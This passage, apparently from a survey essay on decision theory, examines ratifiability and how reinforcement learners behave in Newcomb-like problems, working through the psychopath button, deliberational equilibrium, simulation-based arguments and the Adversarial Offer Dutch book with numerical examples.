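The theorems don't guarantee that the frequencies converge. Bell and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that an ε-greedy agent in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors reaches no limiting frequencies. An agent that has mostly played rock has mostly faced rock, so paper has the best record and the agent moves to paper, then to scissors, and so on. Bell and colleagues ran five agents with ε fixed at 0.01 and average past rewards as Q-values. The agents oscillated between actions, and the oscillations grew longer. This makes sense because the longer the history, the more new rewards it takes to shift an average.

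An agent does better in this game if it fails to converge. If it plays its greedy action 99% of the time, it nearly always draws against its copy and earns about −0.09 per round. If it settled on the strongly ratifiable policy, it would earn −3. But in Death in Damascus, an agent that never settles earns almost none of what the ratifiable policy would have earned. We therefore can't infer much about how well an agent does from whether it converges.

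### Learners that value whole policies

These theorems concern agents that assign values to actions, so they do not apply to a learner that assigns values directly to policies. Oesterheld's 2018 result concerns such learners, as does Max Albert and Ronald Heiner's 2001 work on Newcomb's problem.

How well such a learner does depends on which policies it considers. In Asymmetric Death in Damascus, a learner that compares only "always stay" with "always flee" chooses to flee and earns 5, no more than the ε-greedy agent. To do better, it needs to consider a mixed policy. Considering mixtures in steps of 0.1 would bring it close to the optimum, because staying with probability 0.3 earns 6.65.

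With many states, such a list becomes unmanageable. *Policy evaluation networks*, which Jean Harb and colleagues proposed in 2020, instead learn to predict expected reward from the policy itself. In principle, such a network could learn that more one-boxing leads to more reward. However, the work that Bell and colleagues cite did not involve Newcomb-like problems.

The agent that Aryal and colleagues tested on Newcomb's problem also works from a list of policies. It is "infra-Bayesian", meaning that it can leave some possibilities without probabilities and judge each policy by the worst of them. Aryal and colleagues also report, but only in one sentence and without figures, that the agent chose optimally in both versions of Death in Damascus and in the coordination game.

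Their other experiments test robustness in environments that do not respond to the policy. In one, the agent chooses between two actions. The first pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second pays 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities may change each round in unknown ways. The agent always takes the second action, which guarantees an average payoff of at least 0.4.

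In another experiment, which does involve learning, one action yields a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, but in "risky" worlds the better-looking action sometimes loses 1,000. When 99% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret, meaning its shortfall from the best policy, was 9.6. A greedy Bayesian agent did equally well if it started with the correct probability of a risky world, but its median regret was 609.6 if it started out believing that only 1% of worlds were risky. When only 1% of worlds were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent did worse because of its caution, with a median regret of 39.6 compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent that started with the correct probability.

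All these tasks have a single state and a small set of hypotheses. They leave open how an agent could learn the value of policies in a larger problem where it doesn't already know how the environment responds.

### Policy-gradient learners

*Policy-gradient* methods directly adjust the action probabilities in whichever direction seems to raise expected reward. In 2021, Bell and colleagues left open how these methods behave in NDPs. Later work on performative reinforcement learning gives a partial answer, which depends on whether the gradient includes the environment's response to the policy.

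The ordinary policy gradient compares actions in the current environment. In the bandit version of Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is always better by 5, so the gradient is −5 and the agent lowers its probability p of one-boxing until it always two-boxes. The true gradient is +5, because the policy earns 5 + 5p. The ordinary gradient therefore has the wrong sign at every value of p, even though the learner never uses a Q-value to choose between actions.

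An ordinary policy gradient stops changing the policy exactly when the policy's local gap, as Mandal defines it, is zero. In bandit problems, the policies with zero local gap are the strongly ratifiable ones. Mandal and colleagues also show that gradient steps on an objective with a regularising term, which smooths the problem, converge to a performatively stable policy under certain assumptions about the environment. The problem therefore arises with ordinary policy gradients as well as with methods that value actions.

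*Performative Policy Gradient* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2025) derives the missing terms, which are the policy's effects on rewards and on transitions. In Newcomb's problem, each action's reward rises by 10 per unit of p, so the full gradient is −5 + 10 = 5, and the agent learns to one-box.

To use this method, the agent must know or estimate how the environment changes with its policy, and a model-free agent does neither. The guarantee is also weak. For the main class of environments that Basu and colleagues analyse, the return can still fall short by about R_max/(1 − γ), which is half the range of possible returns when rewards lie between −R_max and R_max. In gridworld experiments with 20 random seeds and 1,000 iterations, their method reached an average return of about 18, while an existing method that seeks stable policies stayed near 0. They note that this gridworld is the only benchmark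 available for performative reinforcement learning.

Chen and Huang estimate the full gradient without a model of the environment. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies and compares their rewards. In Newcomb's problem, policies with p = 0.5 and p = 0.6 earn 7.5 and 8, which gives the correct slope of 5. Chen and Huang prove that the algorithm approaches an optimal policy in polynomial time if the environment responds smoothly, the agent visits every state often enough, and a bonus for randomising is large relative to the environment's sensitivity.

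The optimal policy in this guarantee maximizes reward plus the bonus, so it may not be the policy with the highest reward. If the bonus is λ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how random it is, this optimal policy one-boxes in Newcomb's problem with probability 1/(1 + exp(−5/λ)). With λ = 1, this probability is about 99.3%, and the expected reward is 9.97. With λ = 5, the probability falls to 73% and the expected reward to about 8.66.

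Some learners perform well without settling on a policy. Mandal analyses Hedge, an algorithm that repeatedly multiplies each action's probability by a factor that grows with the action's current value, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. He proves that the collection of policies Hedge has used becomes locally stable on average, however abruptly the environment responds. In a bandit problem, this means no fixed policy would have earned noticeably more against the same sequence of responses.

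No strongly ratifiable policy exists against a Death who goes to the likelier city. With the step size that Mandal recommends for 10,000 rounds, Hedge starts by staying in Damascus with probability 0.5. Death goes to Damascus, so Hedge lowers the probability to about 0.494. Death then goes to Aleppo, Hedge raises the probability back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. The agent earns about 4.97 on average, close to the maximum of 5. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.01 would earn about 0.1, because Death would always go to the city the agent favoured.

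Hedge does well here partly because it changes its policy in small steps and partly because this version learns the value of both actions every round. In Newcomb's problem, the same information leads it to two-box, since two-boxing is worth 5 more every round.

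## Whether a rational choice has to be ratifiable

The theorems about learning show which policies certain agents can settle on, but not whether a rational agent ought to choose one of them. Jeffrey and Harper thought she should, because settling on an unratifiable act gives an agent evidence against it. But nobody can follow this advice in a problem with no ratifiable act, and critics of causal decision theory have emphasized such problems.

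### The psychopath button

In 2007, the philosopher Andy Egan described a case in which an agent can press a button that would kill all psychopaths. She would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but she would much rather live alongside them than die. She doubts that she is one, but she believes that hardly anyone except a psychopath would press the button.

Suppose pressing is worth 10 if she isn't a psychopath and −90 if she is, while refraining is worth 0 either way. She considers herself typical of a population of 1,000 people.

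| | Would press | Would refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopaths | 38 | 12 |
| Others | 2 | 948 |

Before deciding, she gives herself a 5% chance of being a psychopath. Pressing is then worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 90 = 5, so it has the higher causal expected utility. But 38 of the 40 people who would press are psychopaths, so if she supposes that she will press, her probability of being a psychopath rises to 95%. If she supposes that she will refrain, it falls to 12/960, or 1.25%.

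| | Supposing she presses | Supposing she refrains |
|---|---|---|
| Utility of pressing | −85 | 8.75 |
| Utility of refraining | 0 | 0 |

Neither pressing nor refraining is ratifiable. Egan thinks the agent should clearly refrain, and that causal decision theory is wrong to recommend pressing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that versions of the theory that require ratifiability take account of what an act reveals about its own consequences. That explains what is wrong with pressing, but the requirement also rules out refraining.

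The conflict arises in Egan's case only if the agent is confident enough that she isn't a psychopath, given how much she minds dying. If dying had a utility below −790, pressing would look worse than refraining even to someone sure to refrain, so refraining would be ratifiable.

Randomising doesn't help here as it does in Death in Damascus. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, makes this point about Murder Lesion, another of Egan's cases, in which a would-be assassin may have a brain lesion that gives people the nerve to shoot but spoils their aim. Suppose the agent with the button tosses a coin to decide, and that doing so is no evidence about whether she is a psychopath. Her probability of being one stays at 5%, so pressing is worth 5 and the coin toss only 2.5. Since pressing outright would be better, the coin toss isn't ratifiable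 either.

### Falling back on expected utility

A natural repair is a *lexical* rule, under which the agent chooses among the ratifiable acts if there are any and otherwise maximises expected utility. In the button case, she presses if the rule uses causal expected utility at her current probabilities, which is 5 for pressing and 0 for refraining, but refrains if it uses Jeffrey's desirability, which is −85 for pressing and 0 for refraining.

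Skyrms prefers the causal fallback, which he credits to Rabinowicz. He thinks an agent who can see that no act is ratifiable may as well ignore ratifiability and take the act with the highest current expected utility, even though she expects to regret it. In the button case, this means pressing whenever her probability of being a psychopath is below 10%, which Egan finds absurd. The recommendation also depends on when she applies the rule. Once she has all but decided to press, she is about 95% sure that she is a psychopath, so applying the rule again would lead her to refrain.

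The other half of the lexical rule is a problem when the only ratifiable act is a poor one, as in Skyrms's shell game. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives a starker example in the blog post *Back to ratificationism?*. An almost perfect predictor has filled a black box and a white box, and the agent may open one of them or neither.

| | Predictor expected black | Predictor expected white | Predictor expected neither |
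|---|---|---|---|
| Open black | $2 | $1,000 | $0 |
| Open white | $1,000,000 | $1 | $0 |
| Open neither | $0.01 | $0.01 | $0.01 |

If the agent settles on either box, the other one looks better. If she settles on opening neither, she expects both boxes to be empty, so the cent is the best she can get. Opening neither is therefore the only ratifiable act, and the lexical rule selects it. Yet by opening a box she could be almost certain of getting at least a dollar. Anil Gupta raised a similar objection using a choice between smoking cigars, smoking cigarettes and not smoking.

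Schwarz suggests that the mistake lies in the list of options. An agent directly controls her state of mind at the end of deliberation, and that state might be indecision. If states of indecision count as options, one option is to be undecided between the boxes while leaning about 99.9% towards white. If the predictor's expectations match these proportions, each box is worth about $999 to her. This state is ratifiable and far better than opening neither box, so a rule that picks the best ratifiable option now selects it.

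The $999 figure depends on the predictor knowing how strongly the agent leans towards each box but not which one she will open. A predictor who could foresee that too would leave her with $1 or $2. Schwarz also has doubts about cases in which someone punishes indecision or the agent dislikes leaving things open.

### Deliberating to an equilibrium

Joyce argues that an agent who presses the button because it is currently worth 5 has acted too soon. On his reading, causal decision theory tells an agent how to *evaluate* her acts at any given time. She should act on the evaluation only when two further conditions hold:

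- it takes into account all the evidence she has about what her acts would cause;
- it is consistent with her being confident that she will do what maximises expected utility.

The agent's first evaluation fails both conditions. Pressing looks good only because she gives herself a 4% chance of pressing. If she expects to act rationally, discovering that pressing is worth more should make her more confident that she will press, and therefore more confident that she is a psychopath.

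Joyce models the process with a rule from Skyrms, which multiplies the probability of each act by its utility and divides by the average utility. The rule needs positive utilities, so we add 90 to every payoff. Pressing is then worth 95 and refraining 90, with an average of 90.2. The first step raises the probability of pressing from 4% to 0.04 × 95/90.2, or about 4.2%. With the original payoffs, her situation changes as follows.

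| Probability of pressing | Probability that she is a psychopath | Utility of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 5 |
| 6% | 6.9% | 3.1 |
| 9.3% | 10% | 0 |
| 20% | 20% | −10 |

She becomes more inclined to press below 9.3% and less inclined above it. At 9.3% the two acts are equally good, and further thought gives her no reason to change. This is a *deliberational equilibrium*. Joyce holds that she may then rationally perform any act that still has positive probability, because choosing between equally good acts is mere picking. His rule therefore permits her to press the button as well as to refrain.

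Joyce denies that causal decision theory requires the assassin in Murder Lesion to shoot, but he also denies that refraining is the only rational choice. This will only partly satisfy someone who shares Egan's intuition that shooting is irrational, because Joyce still allows it.

In the table, the probability of being a psychopath is fixed at 95% given pressing and 1.25% given refraining. Joyce is more inclined to fix the probability that each type of person presses, at 76% for psychopaths and about 0.2% for others, which makes the equilibrium probability of pressing about 7.8%. He connects the choice between these methods to views about free will, since the second treats the agent's acts as partly an effect of her condition, but he has no principled argument against the first. Under both methods, she ends up with a 10% probability of being a psychopath, because the acts are equally good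 only at that probability.

Frank Arntzenius also thinks that rational deliberation can end in a probability distribution over acts. If the agent ends up pressing, she will be 95% sure that she is a psychopath and will wish she had refrained. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against the rationality of pressing, and Joyce does not. Arntzenius's view is therefore closer to the idea behind ratifiability. But the agent would also regret refraining, so it is hard to see what she is supposed to do when deliberation is over.

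Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject both views because they think deliberation should settle on an option. Schwarz doesn't think it has to. He thinks the agent with the button should become undecided about pressing and unsure whether she is a psychopath, and that causal decision theory, properly understood, already implies this. This seems right about what she should believe, since she should lose her confidence that she isn't a psychopath when she discovers that she wants to press. But it is incomplete as advice about the button, because staying undecided until the opportunity passes has the same effect as refraining.

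### Degrees of ratifiability

Both acts fail the test, but pressing fails it by much more. J. Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett build a rule on this difference. For two options A and B, the *degree of ratifiability* of A is

U(A | A) − U(B | A),

and the better option is the one with the higher degree. A ratifiable act has a degree of at least zero. With the button, the degree is −85 − 0 = −85 for pressing and 0 − 8.75 = −8.75 for refraining. The agent should therefore refrain, as Egan thinks. In the bandit version of Newcomb's problem, the degree is 5 for two-boxing and −5 for one-boxing, so the rule still recommends taking both boxes.

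The rule doesn't always agree with Egan. In Joyce's version of Murder Lesion, shooting is worth 10 without the lesion and −10 with it. The probability of the lesion is 75% supposing that the agent shoots and 12.5% supposing that she refrains. Shooting is then worth −5 on the first supposition and 7.5 on the second. Its degree is therefore −5, compared with −7.5 for refraining, so the rule favours shooting. Joyce (2012) makes shooting with the lesion worth −30. If the probabilities stay the same, the degrees become −20 for shooting and −5 for refraining, and the rule favours refraining. Under graded ratifiability, the verdict in these cases thus depends on how much the agent stands to regret. That is plausible, but it doesn't support the view that refraining is right whatever the exact payoffs.

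The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Jack Spencer's objection that the rule sometimes forbids the option an agent is going to take, even though that option has better prospects than any other, given what taking it reveals. In the Nice Demon, for example, an agent who is certain to choose Act 1 expects 1 from it and nothing from Act 2, but the rule requires Act 2 because its degree is 2 and Act 1's is 1.

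Other defenders leave causal decision theory as it is. In *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), Timothy Luke Williamson accepts that the theory recommends pressing, calls this only "seemingly absurd", and argues that such cases do not refute the theory. Brad Armendt's *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability* defends the unmodified theory in Murder Lesion and compares this defence with those of Arntzenius and Joyce.

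The intuition against pressing may also come from risk aversion, which Solomon suggests, in *Risk averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, could make the button less of a problem. In one common model, a risk-averse agent raises the probability of avoiding the worst outcome to some power k greater than 1. Pressing is then worth −90 + 100 × 0.95^k at her initial probabilities. That is 5 when k is 1, as before, but 0.25 when k is 2 and about −4.3 when k is 3. A sufficiently risk-averse agent therefore refrains without relying on ratifiability. Her choice still isn't ratifiable by ordinary expected utility, so this reply sets aside the ratifiability norm.

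### The argument from success

Another objection to requiring ratifiability is that ratifiable policies, even where they exist, can earn little. In the bandit version of Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10, while the only strongly ratifiable policy earns 5. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, the only strongly ratifiable policy is the worst available. One-boxers argue that rationality cannot require a way of choosing if people who ignore it foreseeably end up richer.

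Causal theorists reply that the comparison is unfair because the two agents faced different boxes. The two-boxer found an empty box and took the 5 available, while the one-boxer found a full box and left with 10 when she could have had 15. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, summarise Joyce's version of this reply as the claim that following causal decision theory makes the best of the situation and following its rival doesn't. They add that no theory's followers can earn the most in every problem, since someone could always pay people just for using a different theory.

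That last point has limited force in Newcomb's problem. The predictor responds to what the agent would do, whichever theory she follows, so a causal theorist who one-boxed would get the money too. The reply about different boxes is stronger, but it assumes that we should judge the agent only by what she does with the boxes in front of her. The Stanford Encyclopedia makes this explicit by distinguishing two standards. *Conditional* rationality takes the agent's circumstances as given, including any caused by her own past mistakes, and by this standard two-boxing is rational. *Nonconditional* rationality also takes those mistakes into account, such as failing to cultivate a disposition to one-box.

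The argument from success doesn't straightforwardly support evidential decision theory either. Suppose both boxes are transparent. Before looking, an agent who follows evidential decision theory would pay to commit herself to one-boxing. Once she sees what the boxes contain, her choice is no longer evidence about their contents, so she takes both. A good predictor will have foreseen this and left one box empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that each theory can explain why its followers change their minds, because the causal theorist has lost her influence over the box and the evidential theorist has lost the evidence her choice would have provided. The policy that the agent would have wanted to adopt in advance does best in both versions.

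### An agent who may be a simulation

Causal decision theory can endorse that policy if the agent can't tell whether she is facing the real boxes or is a simulation run by the predictor, as in Neal's argument for one-boxing against near-perfect predictors. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out how far the idea extends.

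In the bandit version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor samples one action from the agent's policy, which we can treat as running one simulation. She therefore gives probability ½ to being the simulation. If she is, one-boxing causes the predictor to fill the box, and the real agent gets 10 more. If she is the real agent, one-boxing costs her 5. One-boxing is better on average by

½ × 10 − ½ × 5 = 2.5,

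whatever her policy is. Always one-boxing is now the only ratifiable policy. The calculation assumes that she would care about the real agent's earnings even if she were the simulation.

If the predictor is less accurate, the agent needs a rule for dividing her credence among the positions she might be in. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, he fills the box at random, and on tails, he simulates the agent and fills the box only if the simulation one-boxes. He is right 75% of the time. Cooper and colleagues use *Generalised Thirding*, under which the probability of being in a given position is proportional to how many times that position is expected to occur. The real agent after heads, the real agent after tails, and the simulation are equally common, so each position has probability ⅓. With the original payoffs, one-boxing is better by ⅓ × $1,000,000 − ⅔ × $1,000, or about $332,667.

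When all the predictions come from simulations of this kind, a policy π is ratifiable if and only if, for every action a,

the rate at which expected reward changes as π shifts towards a is zero or negative.

The expected reward here includes the environment's response, so the test resembles the full policy gradient rather than the ordinary one. In Newcomb's problem, the advantage of one-boxing given above is half the full gradient of 5, because the agent gives each position a probability of ½. An optimal policy always passes this test, since no small shift can improve on it.

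But other policies may pass as well. In one example from Cooper and colleagues, a variant of the prisoner's dilemma between twins, the agent does best by cooperating with probability about 0.88 and worst by cooperating with probability about 0.36, and both policies are ratifiable. The uniform policy in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors also passes this new test, although it is the worst policy. The simulation argument therefore shows that a causal theorist *may* follow the best advance policy, but she needs a further reason to prefer it to the others.

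How well the argument works depends on how the environment responds to the policy:

- A fixed number of simulations can reproduce the response exactly if its probabilities are polynomials in the action probabilities that one can write with no negative coefficients. A Death who runs the agent's policy three times and goes where most of the runs end is an example.
- If the response is merely continuous, a series of simulation models can approximate it ever more closely, and some sequence of ratifiable policies in these models approaches the optimal policies.
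- If the response is differentiable, the agent can use a model that is accurate only for small changes to her current policy. Cooper and colleagues also give a version that assigns her suitable credences without describing any simulations.

In each case, the agent and her simulations must randomise independently of one another. Cooper and colleagues prove that their results fail without this assumption.

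They also prove that the approach can fail when responses are discontinuous. In some problems, the only optimal policy is not ratifiable under any theory of self-location that meets two modest requirements. The theory must give the agent some credence in being an exact copy of herself that may exist, and no credence in being in a situation that has no chance of occurring.

This can happen when Death goes to the likelier city. The optimal policy stays in Damascus with probability ½, and Death then waits in Damascus. If the agent is the real traveller, she gains 10 by fleeing. If she is part of Death's prediction, her choice makes no difference, because the real traveller will be in each city half the time wherever Death goes. So fleeing looks better as long as she has any credence in being the real traveller.

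A more basic doubt is whether the agent should think she might be a prediction at all. Many predictors would rely on statistics or knowledge of her character, without simulating her. Cooper and colleagues suggest that she might still identify with a prediction that matches her behaviour exactly, on the grounds that only functional properties matter for such identification. That is a substantial claim about minds, and a causal theorist who rejects it still has a reason to two-box.

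### The Adversarial Offer

Two-boxers still gain money in Newcomb's problem, but Oesterheld and Conitzer look for a case in which a causal decision theorist chooses to lose money she could have kept. In their *Adversarial Offer*, a seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday, the seller put $3 into each box that she predicted the buyer would not buy, and her predictions are right 75% of the time.

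Either box contains money with probability 0.25 if the buyer chooses it, so her expected loss from buying is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25. Under evidential decision theory, she should therefore decline.

According to causal decision theory, she should buy a box. Let p₀, p₁ and p₂ be her probabilities that the seller predicted no purchase, B1 and B2, respectively. B1 contains money with probability p₀ + p₂, and B2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These two probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one of them is ½ or more. That box has a causal expected utility of at least ½ × $3 − $1 = $0.50, which is better than declining.

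None of the three options is ratifiable. If the seller's errors are equally likely to go either way, the utilities are as follows.

| | Supposing she buys B1 | Supposing she buys B2 | Supposing she declines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of buying B1 | −$0.25 | $1.625 | $1.625 |
| Utility of buying B2 | $1.625 | −$0.25 | $1.625 |
| Utility of declining | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Ratifiability doesn't recommend the losing purchase, then, but it also rejects declining, which is the only option that avoids a loss. The lexical rule, with the causal fallback, has her buy a box. So does deliberation to an equilibrium, since both boxes are worth about $0.69 once she is sure she will buy one and thinks she is equally likely to buy either. Graded ratifiability does better if we extend it to three options by comparing each with its best alternative. Declining then has a degree of −1.625 and buying either box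 has a degree of −1.875, so she declines.

If the buyer can randomise and the seller samples one action from her policy, the offer becomes a continuous NDP and must have a strongly ratifiable policy. The only such policy is to buy each box half the time, which earns $0.50 on average. She would earn more, about $0.67, by choosing each of the three options a third of the time. That policy is unratifiable because she sometimes declines when buying either box would earn her $1 on average.

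Oesterheld and Conitzer turn the expected loss into a certain one by adding an earlier decision. On Monday, after making her prediction, the seller offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows causal decision theory knows that she would otherwise buy a box on Tuesday and expects to lose $0.25 on it, so she pays. She has lost $0.20 for certain, although she could have refused both offers and lost nothing. A set of offers that guarantees such a loss is called a *Dutch book*.

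### How causal theorists can reply

The seller could still profit with less accuracy if, as one reply claims, nobody could predict a rational buyer this well. A random guess about which of the two boxes the buyer will take is right half the time, and a seller who is right 55% of the time can put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer will then value at least one box at $0.05 or more above its price, while the seller expects to gain about $0.055. People are often at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds. If the buyer were a deterministic computer program, a seller who had its source code could predict it perfectly.

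A buyer who can toss a coin to choose a box may be able to avoid losing money. Ordinary causal decision theory never requires her to toss it, because tossing is at best as good as buying one of the boxes outright. A ratifiability requirement would protect her by requiring the toss, since an even mixture is the only ratifiable option. But the seller can respond by leaving both boxes empty whenever she expects the buyer to randomise. A buyer who decides to toss the coin then expects empty boxes and would do better to decline, so again no option is ratifiable. The buyer could avoid this only if the seller couldn't predict whether she would randomise. Oesterheld and Conitzer think that someone who insists that the seller can't predict this might as well deny that Newcomb-like problems are possible.

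Other causal theorists accept the losses. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a common view on which a series of choices is rational if each choice in it is rational, even if the total result is bad. This defense applies to Monday's fee but not to the single offer. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a change of mind is usually excusable because something has happened in between, such as the predictor's scan of the agent's brain. Between Monday and Tuesday, the only change is that the buyer starts treating Tuesday's purchase as a choice rather than a fact to predict.

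She might instead follow the policy that causal decision theory would have had her commit to at the outset. Refusing both offers is better than paying the fee, so this *policy-CDT* avoids the Dutch book. An agent who follows it still buys a box when the seller makes the single offer, because the prediction has already happened. Her choice can also depend on whether she faced an irrelevant decision earlier. Suppose she decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, the predictor scans her on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. She one-boxes, because her policy is fixed on Thursday, before the scan. If she had no peppermint decision to make, her first decision would come after the scan, and she would two-box.

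Oesterheld and Conitzer are more hopeful about imprecise probabilities. The buyer may consider a range of probabilities for each prediction, including some that make B1 probably empty and others that make B2 probably empty. If she judges each option by the least favourable probabilities in the range, both purchases look like losses and she declines. The infra-Bayesian agent described earlier judges policies in a similar way. An agent following this rule also takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing gives 5 more whatever the probabilities. But the rule lets the buyer reach the safe choice without checking whether it is ratifiable.

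Solomon makes a related suggestion about the Frustrater, a similar case by Spencer and Ian Wells with a safe third option. People who prefer that option may be averse to risk, and causal theorists can treat this preference as they treat risk aversion elsewhere, by allowing for it or by explaining it away. Oesterheld and Conitzer stipulate a risk-neutral buyer, but the same idea applies to a cautious one. Her caution stops her from buying only while she thinks the seller was about equally likely to have expected her to choose either box. With k = 2 in the model above, a box that is full with probability ½ is worth −1 + 3 × 0.25 = −$0.25, so she declines. If she thinks one of the boxes is 90% likely to be full, it is worth −1 + 3 × 0.81 = $1.43, so she buys it.
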